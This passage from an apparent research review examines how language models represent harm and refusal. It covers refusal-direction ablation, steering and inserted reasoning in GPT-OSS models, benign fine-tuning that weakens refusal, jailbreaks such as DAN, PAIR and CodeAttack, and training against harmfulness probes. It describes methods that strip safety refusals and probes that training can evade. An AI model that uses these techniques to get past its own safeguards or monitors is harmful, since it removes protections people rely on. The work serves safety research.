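On 24 prompts that all four models had refused, the effect was less complete. In the R1-distilled Llama, the average score reached 0.89 with the reasoning direction removed but only 0.29 with the prompt direction removed. In the other three models, removing the prompt direction worked slightly better. Yang and colleagues studied the R1-distilled Llama, so their result may overstate how much written reasoning contributes to refusal in other models.

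After the prompt direction was removed, GPT-OSS-20B hardly ever refused when it reached an answer. Its average score was only 0.56 because 40% of its responses never finished, some of them stuck in endless loops, and each of these counted as 0. Dividing 0.56 by the 60% that finished gives about 0.94. The low average therefore reflects damage to the model's ability to stop reasoning, rather than partial resistance to the ablation. Removing the reasoning direction also lowered most scores on tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning, typically by 5% to 30% of their original value. Arditi and colleagues had found almost no such damage in chat models that do not reason.

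The two directions had low cosine similarity in every model, and the reasoning direction worked best in deeper layers. These results fit the two-signal account, but they would also fit a single cone of refusal directions like the one Wollschläger and colleagues describe, because ablating either direction removed most refusals. The ablated models wrote new reasoning as well as new answers, so this experiment changes both sources at once and cannot separate their effects.

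The reasoning that models wrote after ablation bears more directly on how they represent harm. In one published example, GPT-OSS-20B first wrote that a request about poisoning pets was disallowed. With the direction removed, it still noted that instructions could be misused, but it supposed that the user might want material for a story and complied. Qwen3-8B, also with the direction removed, warned in its final answer that blackmail with explicit images is illegal in many jurisdictions, then gave steps for it. Ablation seems to have left these models able to recognise the harm but less likely to act on that recognition. There are few examples, though, and a model can write a routine warning without representing much about the request.

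### Three directions in GPT-OSS-120B

GPT-OSS-120B provides more direct evidence about safety reasoning than the R1 distilled models. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI used deliberative alignment after pretraining to teach both models to refuse a wide range of content, resist jailbreaks and prioritize instructions in the order OpenAI set.

*A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* (ICML 2026) examined the larger model by combining steering with *prefilling*, which means inserting a chain of thought that the model did not write. It used the results to derive three directions in the residual stream. The *harmful vector* captures how harmful the request appears before any deliberation, the *mismatch vector* tracks whether the prompt and the reasoning fit together, and the *refusal vector* is the standard refusal direction.

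Steering along the harmful vector changed the model's behaviour smoothly, though strong steering reduced its general ability. Of the three vectors, the refusal vector best separated its two groups but worked worst for steering. The model deliberated endlessly instead of switching cleanly between refusing and complying. GPT-OSS-20B also got stuck in loops when Yamaguchi and colleagues removed its refusal direction, so the failure appears in both model sizes and under two kinds of intervention.

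The mismatch vector affected how far the model relied on its own reasoning. Steering in one direction made the model comply at once, while steering in the other produced circular, self-doubting reasoning. When the researchers combined mismatch steering with harmless inserted reasoning, the model complied with harmful prompts on which neither method had worked alone, and its abilities suffered less than under refusal steering. The combination also produced working harmful behaviour on AgentHarm, a test of harmful tasks for models that use tools.

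The study concludes that refusal in deliberatively aligned models comes from three things acting together: an early, intuitive sense of harm, the written reasoning, and a mechanism that determines whether the reasoning can override the intuition. This goes further than the sum s + t. In a sum, harmless reasoning always weakens refusal by the same amount. With a gate m between 0 and 1, the model would refuse when

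s + m·t > 0

Suppose that s = 2 and harmless reasoning contributes t = −3. With m = 0.3, the total is 1.1 and the model refuses, because it largely disregards reasoning that doesn't match the request. With m = 1, the total is −1 and it complies. Changing m when there is no harmful content to reason away, or inserting the reasoning while m stays low, might do little. This matches the prompts on which the model stopped refusing only when both changes were made. A plain sum could also produce that pattern if each change alone were too small to cross the threshold, so the result does not establish a gate. Better evidence for a gate is that steering along the mismatch vector produced self-doubt and loops as well as changing how often the model refused.

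The mismatch vector might partly detect text that the model would not have written, because inserted reasoning often differs from the model's own in style as well as in its fit with the prompt. Using reasoning sampled from the same model for a different request would help separate the effect of style from that of fit.

Reblitz-Richardson reached a compatible view of the smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B. Its refusals depend on the harm signal, but its chain of thought can still change whether it refuses. A deliberatively aligned model can therefore represent a request as harmful and comply with it anyway. It would take something like Zhao and colleagues' reply-inversion test to determine whether the harmful vector in the larger model represents harm or is an early form of the decision to refuse.

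### Why the most separable direction can steer badly

How well a direction separates two groups and how strongly it affects an answer are different quantities. The first, d′, depends only on the gap between the group means and the spread. For the second, let u be a direction of length one and g the gradient of the refusal score, meaning the change in the vector that would raise the score fastest. A push of strength α along u then changes refusal by about

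α (g · u)

for small pushes. The gradient does not appear in d′, and the spread does not appear in the effect of the push.

Suppose the means are 4 apart along each of two directions. The first has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a g · u of 0.1, and the second has a standard deviation of 2 and a g · u of 0.5. The d′ is 8 along the first and 2 along the second, but a push of 4 changes refusal by 0.4 along the first and by 2 along the second. That push is eight standard deviations along the first direction and two along the second, so pushing along the first is more likely to produce vectors that the model never otherwise computes.

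The refusal vector in GPT-OSS-120B may be a direction of the first kind. Reblitz-Richardson found the refusal signal in GPT-OSS-20B at four positions, and at each one it lay in the lowest-variance tenth of the residual stream. A narrow spread raises d′ and makes a push of any given size more extreme. The vector could also mostly reflect a decision that the model has already made elsewhere. It would then separate refusals from other answers very well, but changing it would not undo that decision.

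The brittleness may also come from the architecture. Each mixture-of-experts block in GPT-OSS-120B has 128 small networks, called experts, and sends each token to the four that score highest on the current residual vector. Steering can change which four are chosen, so a small increase in strength may abruptly change the computation. But the harmful vector worked smoothly in the same model, so this doesn't happen equally along every direction.

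A higher d′ on a refusal direction after safety training would not mean that the model relies on that direction more. To test that, researchers would have to steer the model along the direction before and after training, using a push of the same size relative to the spread of activations along it.

### Evidence from finished models

None of these three studies shows what safety training changed, because each intervenes on models whose training is complete. The harmful vector in GPT-OSS-120B could date from pretraining, as the harm directions in OLMo largely do. OpenAI taught the model to reason and to apply its safety policies in the same phase, after pretraining, and released no version from before that phase. OpenAI also filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity. This filtering may have affected how the model represented some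 kinds of harm before safety training began.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* took measurements before and after training with other safety methods. The AUROC of its first-token probe fell by 0.11 on average after training on safety reasoning written by other models, as in STAR-1, but stayed about the same after training on the model's own safety reasoning. Training on other models' reasoning therefore seems to make whether the model refuses depend less on what it has computed by the time it starts to write. This changes either how the request affects the decision or when the model decides. The probe predicted refusal rather than harm, so the harm signal may not have changed.

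Copied safety reasoning can make a model refuse less often than it did before. STAR-1 lowered harmful compliance in Qwen3-8B from 86.9% to 41.0%. But in GPT-OSS-20B, which had already been trained with deliberative alignment, it raised harmful compliance from 26.5% to 71.7% and cut refusals of harmless prompts from 44.9% to 14.8%.

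## What remains when fine-tuning weakens refusal

When fine-tuning on harmless data weakens a safety-trained model's refusals, researchers can check whether the model's representation of harm weakens too.

Cao and colleagues ran this experiment on eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, seven dense and one mixture-of-experts. They fine-tuned each model separately on five harmless datasets: three of varied instructions (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca), one of school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and one of medical exam questions (MedQA). They used LoRA with three random seeds per dataset, which made 120 runs of 200 steps (1,600 examples) each. In another 18 runs, they updated all the weights of two models, bringing the total to 138 fine-tuned versions.

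In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer rose by at least 10 percentage points. The instruction datasets caused most of the increase. Llama-3.1-8B answered the request about robbing a bank with a plan after training on Alpaca, but still refused it after training on GSM8K.

### The harm reading at the request

Cao and colleagues applied frozen probes from each original chat model to its fine-tuned versions and report how much of the original separation survived:

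retention = d′ in the fine-tuned version / d′ in the original chat model

At the request's last token, retention was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 versions. One version of Ministral-8B complied with 91.7% of harmful requests, up from 24.3% before fine-tuning, yet its retention was 1.03. In the versions that lost refusals, a request's vector typically moved by about half the distance between the harmful and harmless averages, but the separation along the probe's direction remained intact.

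The separation fell much further at the template's last token. The table gives median retention at both positions for several kinds of probe and test request.

| Probe and test requests | Request's last token, refusal weakened | Request's last token, refusal kept | Template's last token, refusal weakened | Template's last token, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
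| Refit probe | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen probe, XSTest pairs | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Frozen probe, requests from new sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Frozen probe for request length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The results for requests from new sources are less clear-cut than the headline figure. The main test requests have the same differences of style as the probe's training data, and harmless fine-tuning is unlikely to change how a model represents those differences. On requests from new sources, the versions that lost refusals kept 84% of the separation at the request. If the original AUROC was 0.90, the earlier formula gives a d′ of 1.81, and 84% of that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.86. The harm signal therefore largely survived, but it weakened slightly more in the versions that lost refusals.

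### Changes at the end of the template

Some change at the template's last token is expected, because every training example teaches the model what to write from there. The probe for request length roughly measures this general effect. Its retention fell to 0.72 even in versions that kept their refusals, and to 0.58 in those that lost them. The harm probe's retention differed much more between the two groups, at 0.87 and 0.38. In each of the eight models, the harm probe's retention was also lower in every version that lost refusals than in any version that kept them. The same was true of the length probe in only two models.

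Across all 138 versions, the rank correlation between the rise in harmful answers and retention was −0.87 at the template's last token but only 0.16 at the request's last token. The relation at the template's last token holds best within a single model. Some versions of Gemma-3-12B retained less than half of the separation even though harmful answers rose by 8 points or less, while Qwen3-32B retained more than half after larger rises.

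Only the scores for harmful requests changed, moving towards the harmless side. The gap between the harmful and harmless averages shrank to 53% of its original size, and the spread of the harmful scores grew by 30% because some moved much further than others. The model tended to answer the requests whose scores moved furthest. On a scale where the original model's harmless average is 0 and its harmful average is 1, the median score at the template's last token was 0.39 for answered harmful requests and 0.62 for refused ones. At the request's last token, the median for answered requests was still 0.95.

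After training on Alpaca, for example, Llama answered a request for tools that scrape email addresses. The score for that request fell from 0.65 to 0.01 at the template's last token but rose from 0.84 to 0.90 at the request's last token. The score for a request about stealing personal information barely changed at the template's last token, and Llama still refused it. The score for a request about culturing resistant bacteria at home dropped from 0.97 to 0.30, but Llama still declined, with a warning instead of its stock refusal. So the score tracks a tendency to refuse but does not determine whether the model refuses.

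Chat models often refuse harmless requests written to look harmful, and these requests provide further evidence that this score reflects refusal. At the original threshold, the probe at the template's last token classified 47% to 83% of them as harmful, while the probe at the request's last token classified only 1% to 6% as harmful. But this second probe also identified only 27% to 51% of harmful requests from new sources.

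Of the three possible effects of training, this pattern best fits a change in the link from harm to refusal. In five of the eight models, the change was visible by the middle of the network, so it was not confined to the layers that choose the next word. It also began early in training. In the LoRA runs that ended with weaker refusal and had saved checkpoints, median retention had already fallen to 0.50 after 25 steps, when harmful answers had risen by 9 of their eventual 22 points. A change that comes first may still be a side effect, and Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either position. They did not steer the models, so nobody knows whether restoring the signal at the template's last token would restore refusal.

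The main results concern models that answer directly. The researchers switched thinking off in the dense Qwen models, so the last token of the template came after an empty reasoning block. They treated the R1-distilled Llama-8B separately. It almost stopped reasoning after fine-tuning, and its retention at the request was 1.01 to 1.04. The researchers used language models to judge the answers. They did not test reinforcement learning, languages other than English, or models above 32 billion parameters.

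### Fine-tuning on reasoning tasks

*When Thinking Backfires* seems to contradict the finding that models still recognize harm after fine-tuning weakens refusal. It reports that fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on GSM8K made the model worse at distinguishing harmful inputs from harmless ones. Harmful answers to HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful requests, rose by 8.7 points.

The study's only figure for the internal change, however, concerns refusal. The study used a probe to distinguish refused from fulfilled harmful requests, reading it at the line break inside the empty reasoning block. In layers after the 22nd, the average probe score there fell from 0.336 to 0.188, a drop of 44%. Cao and colleagues also found a weaker signal when refusal weakened, at the token just after that block in their Qwen models. Neither result shows a loss at the request's last token.

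The score itself is also hard to interpret. For a vector y, it is the dot product

s = y · r

where r is the difference between the averages of the two groups. If the reported figures are averages of these products, they depend on the length of the vectors. Suppose that fine-tuning shrank every vector by a quarter and the researchers then recomputed r. Both factors would shrink, and the score would fall by

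1 − 0.75² ≈ 44%

with no change in d′. Nothing suggests that this happened, but a drop in the score alone cannot exclude it.

The training also differed. *When Thinking Backfires* made three passes through GSM8K's more than 7,400 problems, about 22,000 examples counting repeats, and put the worked solutions inside the model's reasoning block. Cao and colleagues used 1,600 examples with thinking turned off. Their Qwen3-8B kept refusing after training on GSM8K and retained 88% to 89% of the separation at the template's last token.

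In OLMo-2-13B, fine-tuning on GSM8K raised harmful answers by 23 to 35 points. Retention fell to between 0.20 and 0.23 at the template's last token, the lowest of any LoRA run, but was 1.04 at the request. Training on mathematical reasoning can therefore weaken refusal severely while a frozen probe at the request still separates the same kinds of requests as well as before.

The kind of reasoning a model is fine-tuned on matters, as well as its subject. *When Thinking Backfires* compared fine-tuning on GSM8K with fine-tuning on a version that kept the stories but asked only for facts stated in them, such as what Natalia sold to her friends. Across eight models, harmful answers rose by about 5 points on average with the original problems and hardly changed with the modified ones. The paper also used GPT-4o-mini to edit longer solutions to the same problems, either adding shortcuts such as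 unchecked assumptions or removing them. In Qwen3-4B, harmful answers rose by 22 points after training on the solutions with added shortcuts and fell by almost 6 after training on those with shortcuts removed. Neither set of solutions taught the model anything about harm, but training on them changed how it treated harmful requests.

To explain this, the researchers looked for neurons involved in both safety and mathematics. They selected neurons that became more active when a request included an explicit statement of malicious intent, which made the model refuse more. Setting these neurons to zero raised harmful answers by 13 points on average. It also lowered mathematical accuracy by 18 points, compared with 7 points for random neurons. Safety and mathematics therefore seem to share some neurons. But the added statement also makes a request more openly harmful, so these neurons could represent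 harm, refusal or both.

### Thinking on and off with the same weights

Behaviour can also change without any training. Qwen3 models let users switch thinking on or off, and *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two modes using the same weights. *When Thinking Backfires* made the same comparison on HEx-PHI. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe final answer in each study.

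| Qwen3 model | Latif and colleagues, thinking off | Latif and colleagues, thinking on | *When Thinking Backfires*, thinking off | *When Thinking Backfires*, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% | – | – |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% | – | – |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% | 9.8% | 15.7% |
| 32B | – | – | 7.6% | 23.1% |

Thinking raised the rate in every row, although the increase Latif and colleagues found for the 8B model was not quite significant (p = 0.0535). When they also counted unsafe content in the reasoning, the increase was larger, at 5 to 13 points, and clearly significant for all four model sizes.

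When the switch comes after the user's text, it cannot affect the harm reading at the request's last token, yet the 32B model still gave three times as many harmful answers. Fine-tuning experiments cannot hold that reading exactly constant.

Latif and colleagues also audited 12 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. Its developer started with one base model and trained an Instruct branch, which answers directly, and a Think branch, which reasons first. Each branch went through supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of unsafe final answers on SORRY-Bench and on AILuminate, another set of harmful requests.

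| OLMo 3 7B checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then made both branches less safe. The branches differ in data and objectives as well as reasoning, so the higher rates in the Think branch are not evidence that learning to reason caused them. In a third group of checkpoints, trained from the base model with reinforcement learning alone, rates on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% to 55.7% depending on the training objective.

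Latif and colleagues did not examine the models' internals. In the Instruct branch, however, unsafe answers on AILuminate doubled after supervised fine-tuning, although Maruyama and Pace saw no further rotation of the harm directions after that stage. This also suggests that refusal can weaken while the model's representation of harm stays much the same, though d′ can change even when the direction is stable.

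### Reactivating safety with little training

If a model that gives harmful answers still represents harm, a little training might be enough to make it refuse. Training on 700 examples repaired the refusal cliff, which is consistent with this. Two other studies argue that reasoning models have safety knowledge they fail to use.

*R1-ACT* (In et al., 2025) tested whether R1-distilled models can recognize harmful requests, using 50 harmful and 50 harmless ones. One test asked the models directly whether each request was harmful. The other started the model's reasoning with a sentence that was about to classify the request, then compared the probabilities of "harmful" and "benign" as the next word. The distilled models complied with most harmful requests, but they did about as well on both tests as ordinary instruction-tuned models. A correct answer to a direct question does not show that a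 model makes the same judgment unprompted. Both tests also measure the model's outputs rather than the internal activations that a probe reads at the request's last token.

Simply asking the models to judge each request before responding reduced harmful compliance from 83% to 51% in the R1-distilled Llama-8B. The researchers then trained the models on 1,000 examples of reasoning that restates the request and assesses whether it is harmful before turning to the task. For harmful requests, the example ends with a fixed sentence saying the request needs no further consideration. Training an 8B model took 90 minutes on one graphics card. The table shows what each component contributed in Llama-8B.

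| Training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Average score on mathematics and coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 99.6% | 58.1% |
| Refusals without the reasoning steps | 2.1% | 65.2% | 54.1% |
| Refusals with the reasoning steps | 7.8% | 25.2% | 58.7% |
| The same, with 100 harmless examples | 9.8% | 88.0% | 59.8% |

Training on plain refusals stopped harmful answers at least as well as training on safety reasoning did. The reasoning steps mainly protected the model's other abilities. This effect was clearer in the R1-distilled Qwen-7B, whose performance fell from 72.6% before training to 69.8% with the reasoning steps and 55.8% without them. The reasoning steps alone made the model refuse more harmless prompts, but adding the 100 harmless examples reversed that. Because In et al. did not combine plain refusals with harmless examples, it is unclear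 whether the final model's better selectivity depends on reasoning about harm at all.

Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, make a stronger claim. They argue that reasoning training leaves a model's safety mechanisms in place but masks them. To unmask them, they estimated how much each part of the network matters for a kind of data from the size of its weights W and of its inputs X:

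importance = |W| × length of X

Removing the 40% of neurons that mattered most for reasoning problems, except those also among the top 30% for safety examples, made the R1-distilled Llama-8B and Qwen-7B clearly safer. Removing a random 20% of neurons had no such effect.

The method, SafeReAct, then trains a LoRA correction that brings the full model's vectors for harmful prompts closer to the pruned model's, while keeping its vectors for reasoning problems unchanged. The target vectors reflect both the pruning and an added reminder not to produce harmful content. On JailbreakBench, harmful answers fell from 33% to zero in Llama-8B and from 45% to 1% in Qwen-7B. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by only one point in each model.

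The results show that a small change can make these models refuse, but the evidence that this uncovers an existing mechanism is weaker. Li and colleagues chose how much to prune by checking which settings made the model safe on JailbreakBench. Their pruning rule protected neurons important for safety examples, so what remained was likely to favour refusal. As they acknowledge, the R1 distilled models did not start from safety-trained ones, so there was no earlier safety training for reasoning to mask. Any hidden tendency to refuse must have come from pretraining or from R1's own answers. SafeReAct cut OpenThinker-7B's harmful answers from 43% to zero, and this result fits the claim better because that model comes from a safety-trained one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

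Latif and colleagues used even fewer prompts, 30, to restore some safety to VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model derived from Qwen2.5-3B. They repeatedly tried small random changes to the model's weights and moved the weights towards the changes that earned a higher safety reward. Unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, close to the 10.5% of Qwen2.5-3B. They ran the training once and used the same language model to judge responses in training and testing.

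### Losing refusal and learning it

It is tempting to run the fine-tuning results backwards and conclude that, since a model can lose refusal without losing its harm reading, safety training must have added refusal without sharpening that reading. This does not follow. Retention compares a fine-tuned model with the safety-trained model it came from, whereas the effect of safety training is

gain = d′ in the safety-trained model / d′ in the base model

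Suppose safety training raised d′ from 4 to 6 in one model and left it at 6 in another. If harmless fine-tuning then weakens refusal in both models but leaves d′ at 6, retention is 1 in both cases, so retention cannot show whether safety training raised d′.

The two kinds of training also differ in what they reward. Harmless datasets contain almost no harmful requests, so fine-tuning on them doesn't reward a model for treating harmful and harmless requests alike, and the model can keep the distinction it already had. Refusal training does reward a model for telling them apart, especially when it includes harmless requests that look harmful. Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning on harmful requests is a stronger test because it rewards the same response to both kinds, and the harm signal still hardly changed. But this may be only because weakening the signal's link to refusal takes a smaller change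 to the model than erasing the distinction.

Refusal may also require a clear enough harm signal, a link from that signal to refusal, and a tendency to act on it. If so, breaking any one of these would stop refusals, but building refusal may require work on all of them. The fine-tuning in these experiments also lasted only a few hundred steps, which may reach only the part that is easiest to change. A developer's full safety training can run much longer and alter earlier stages of processing.

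*R1-ACT* and SafeReAct come closer to testing how a model learns to refuse, although both describe their methods as reactivation, because the R1 distilled models had no documented safety training to restore. Training on 1,000 examples was enough to produce refusals, which suggests that the models already had a usable harm signal. But neither study measured d′ at the request before and after training, so the training may have sharpened the signal as well as connecting it to refusal.

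## Training aimed directly at internal states

Kim and colleagues reported that TARS separates harmful prompts from harmless ones more widely. If so, the wider separation is a side effect of training on what the model writes. Other methods include the model's internal vectors in the training objective. They show what a deliberate change to a model's representations looks like and how the attempt can fail, although they do not teach the model to reason.

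### Raising the harm and refusal signals together

*HARC* (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) responds to the separation that Zhao and colleagues found between the harm and refusal directions. It first examines successful jailbreaks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. DAN prompts, which ask the model to play an unrestricted persona, kept a strong harm signal at the request's last token but had a weak refusal signal at the template's last token. Requests rewritten by PAIR showed the reverse. CodeAttack, which hides a request in a programming task, weakened both signals, so its prompts looked much like harmless ones on both measures.

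The PAIR result is awkward for a simple account of refusal, because the model complied even though its refusal signal was active.

The researchers then averaged the vectors over the first 32 tokens of the model's reply and computed a second pair of directions. They needed harmful replies for this, which they obtained by removing the refusal direction:

reply harm = harmful replies − harmless replies

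reply refusal = refusals − harmful replies

With the DAN and PAIR jailbreaks, the harm signal was strong during the reply, even where it had been weak in the prompt. The researchers conclude that the model recognises harmful content while writing it. But the harmful words the model has already written are part of its input, so the signal may come from reading them.

HARC trains the model at both places. Let p be the cosine between the vector at the request's last token and the harm direction, and q the cosine between the vector at the template's last token and the refusal direction. For a harmful prompt, the loss is

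max(0, 0.5 − p) + max(0, 0.5 − q)

and for a harmless one it is

max(0, p) + max(0, q)

If a harmful prompt has p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, the loss is 0.4 and comes entirely from the weak refusal signal. The same terms apply to the averaged reply vectors. Another term trains the model to write refusals to harmful prompts, and a KL penalty discourages changes to its word probabilities on harmless ones.

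This loss does not make q depend on p. Training raises each signal separately, so HARC aims to sharpen the distinction between prompts as well as strengthen the refusal signal. After training, the harm and refusal directions were more similar in the trained layers and those above them. Without a steering test, this similarity does not show that the harm direction now causes refusal more strongly.

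The table compares HARC with six baselines, including the original models. The harm score is GPT-4o's average rating of the answers to four kinds of jailbreak, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The refusal figures are for harmless XSTest prompts.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, harm score | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless prompts refused | Qwen2.5-7B, harm score | Qwen2.5-7B, harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
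| None (original model) | 0.430 | 10.9% | 0.632 | 9.1% |
| Supervised refusals | 0.157 | 23.9% | 0.257 | 33.9% |
| DPO | 0.067 | 48.8% | 0.324 | 16.5% |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.120 | 11.3% | 0.509 | 5.7% |
| RepBend | 0.078 | 87.8% | 0.019 | 100.0% |
| CAST (steering only, no training) | 0.355 | 28.3% | 0.589 | 12.6% |
| HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% | 0.133 | 2.6% |
| HARC followed by DPO | 0.015 | 10.0% | 0.260 | 5.7% |

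Circuit Breakers and RepBend also train on internal vectors, moving those for harmful inputs away from their original positions. RepBend had lower harm scores than HARC, but it made the models refuse nearly everything, and its Qwen version failed almost every test of following instructions. These failures may be due to poor tuning, since HARC's developers had to reimplement RepBend.

In an ablation with only the refusal examples and the KL penalty, the average harm score on three of the jailbreaks was 0.233 in Llama and 0.400 in Qwen. Adding the internal terms lowered these scores to 0.120 and 0.173. Most of the reduction in over-refusal came from the KL penalty, which by itself cut refusals of harmless prompts from 23.9% to 6.5% in Llama.

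The developers had already instruction-tuned both models, and further supervised training on refusals still left them more vulnerable than HARC did. Ordinary safety training therefore seems to have left the link from harm to refusal weak for disguised requests. Neither model had been trained to reason about safety, so it is unknown whether such training leaves the same weakness.

CodeAttack remained the hardest jailbreak, with harm scores of 0.290 in Llama and 0.340 in Qwen after HARC. The researchers say that the loss can only amplify a signal that already exists, because its gradient shrinks when a vector has little of the harm direction in it. But the gradient of a cosine p with respect to a vector x has length

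√(1 − p²) / |x|

which is largest when p is zero. The loss would push hardest on exactly these prompts if they were in the training data. A likelier explanation is that the training data contained few or no prompts like them. HARC might then be able to build a harm signal where there was none, though nobody has shown this.

The change is also easy to undo. Fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples was enough to break HARC's protection.

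### Training against a harmfulness probe

HARC recomputes its directions every 200 steps because training moves the vectors they describe. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* (ICML 2026) shows what can happen without such updates. It starts with instruction-tuned models that do not refuse, either because researchers removed their refusal direction or because they never had a refusal mechanism. A probe provides the only signal for safer behaviour.

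*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes this kind of training in more detail, using Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusal direction removed and Mistral 7B Instruct. The researchers fitted a probe on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers, reading the residual stream at the answer's tokens. The probe gives each token's vector x a score

z = w · x + b

which is positive when the probe classifies the token as harmful. At every training step, the model writes new answers, and the loss is the average over their tokens of

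max(0, 1 + z)

plus a KL penalty on harmless examples. The loss reaches zero only when every token scores −1 or lower.

When the probe stayed frozen, the models kept giving harmful answers. Training lowered the loss by shifting the models' vectors across the probe's fixed boundary, but harm remained linearly encoded. When the researchers kept updating the probe as the model changed, harmful answers fell substantially, with little loss of general ability. Fitting a new probe at each step also worked.

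Suppose, for example, that harmful answers score 3 on average and harmless ones −3, each with a standard deviation of 1. At a threshold of zero, the probe catches 99.9% of harmful answers. If training lowers every score by 5, the averages become −2 and −8, and the frozen probe catches only 2.3%. But d′ is still 6 and AUROC has not changed, because both groups moved by the same amount, so the only problem is that the threshold is now too high.

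Training could also rotate the direction that separates the groups, or erase the distinction. Comparing the results of a frozen probe and a refit probe shows which of the three cases occurred.

| What training does | Frozen probe, harmful answers caught at the old threshold | Frozen probe, d′ | Refit probe, d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts both groups towards the harmless side | Falls | Stays the same | Stays the same |
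| Rotates the direction that separates them | Usually falls | Falls | Stays the same |
| Erases the distinction | Usually falls | Falls | Falls |

A fall in a frozen probe's score is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped representing harm. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) reports that probes retrained after probe-based fine-tuning often reached similar accuracy. A frozen probe that keeps its d′ is more informative, as in Cao and colleagues' benign fine-tuning experiments, where the training did not reward a lower score.

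The models trained against updated probes rarely refuse outright. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama explained that a "bomb" in cooking is a very tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. This behaviour persisted after attempts to remove a refusal direction, probably because it did not depend on one. A study that looked only for changes in the refusal direction could miss this kind of safety.

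After the training, new probes could still separate harmful answers from harmless ones. This is possible because the researchers updated the probes during training on a fixed set of labelled answers, so a model could stop writing harmful text and still represent such text as harmful when reading it.

The fajita recipe doesn't show whether the model represented the request as harmful and steered away from it, or whether training made it more likely to interpret "bomb" innocently in the first place. The probes cover only the answers, so they cannot distinguish these possibilities, but a probe at the request's last token could. The distinction also matters for reasoning-based safety training, because a model that mistakes dangerous requests for harmless ones may give safer answers even though it has become worse at recognizing harm.

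### The refusal vector after preference training

A fixed direction can also lose some of its effect when researchers steer with it during training. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, studied preference training on Dolci, an open dataset used for the Olmo models. Some of Dolci's examples favour complying with unsafe requests. Training on it made all four tested models (two Llama and two Olmo, 7 to 70 billion parameters) refuse harmful requests less often.

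The researchers tried several remedies. One filtered the data, and another, reward shaping, changed the reward r to

r′ = r + λs

where s is a score for refusal that they read from the model's internals and λ sets its weight. Reward shaping most consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones.

They also steered the models during training. One version pushed the vectors away from refusal while the model was trained on the preferred responses, so that training would have to strengthen refusal in the weights to compensate. Another pushed them towards refusal on the rejected responses. This steering accounted for the refusals in those responses, which reduced the pressure on the model to learn not to refuse.

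To see what each method had done to the refusal mechanism, Bhalla and colleagues took the refusal vector from before preference training and added it to the trained models at different strengths. The refusal rate followed an S-shaped curve, roughly

refusal rate = σ(a + γα)

where σ is the logistic function, α is the strength of the push, a is the model's tendency to refuse without a push, and γ is the vector's effect. With γ = 1, lowering a from 2 to 0 cuts refusals from 88% to 50%, and a push of 2 restores them. If γ falls to 0.25, the same recovery takes a push of 8.

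The old vector still worked after every method except steering on the preferred responses, which weakened its effect. A new vector computed from that trained model was also less effective than usual, though the drop was smaller. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the model learned to bypass the steering because the steering conflicted with the training data. The frozen probe failed similarly because training satisfied the probe's objective without producing the intended change.

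With the other methods, refusal rates rose in some cases and fell in others, but the original vector remained effective. A model can therefore refuse much more or less often without acquiring a new refusal mechanism. Plotting the same curves for Nguyen and colleagues' plain and reasoning versions would help show whether their different refusal directions affect how they refuse.

### Matched refusals after different histories

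Two models that behave alike can also differ internally because of earlier training. *DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained pairs of Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. One model in each pair received safety training on 1,000 examples. The other first learned to give harmful answers to the same 1,000 prompts, then received the same safety training. After training, both models answered fewer than 0.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench.

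The researchers read the models' internal states with a *Jacobian lens*. It estimates how a vector in an earlier layer would affect the final layer, and uses that estimate to convert the vector into likely words. They kept the top 20 words at four points in each answer. A language model then counted the words that named a harmful goal or a means of achieving it, without being given the name of the model that produced them. Words indicating caution or awareness of danger went into separate categories.

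Models with previous harmful training had a higher number of dangerous words per list of 20, on average. In the middle and later layers, the difference was about 0.07 words per list in the smallest and largest models and 0.11 in the 4B model, which is roughly one extra word in every nine lists for the 4B model. The difference was near zero in the first layer and peaked at 0.26 around the middle of the 4B model. In the 7B model, however, the counts for cyber abuse and identity-based abuse were lower after harmful training.

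In one case, a 4B model refused a request while the word "phishing" appeared in 5 of the 72 lists that the lens produced from its vectors. After training on 200 harmful examples, the model complied with the same request and used that word. A model has to understand a request to refuse it sensibly, so the word alone is not a sign of danger. Comparing the model before and after training gives better evidence of a difference in its internals.

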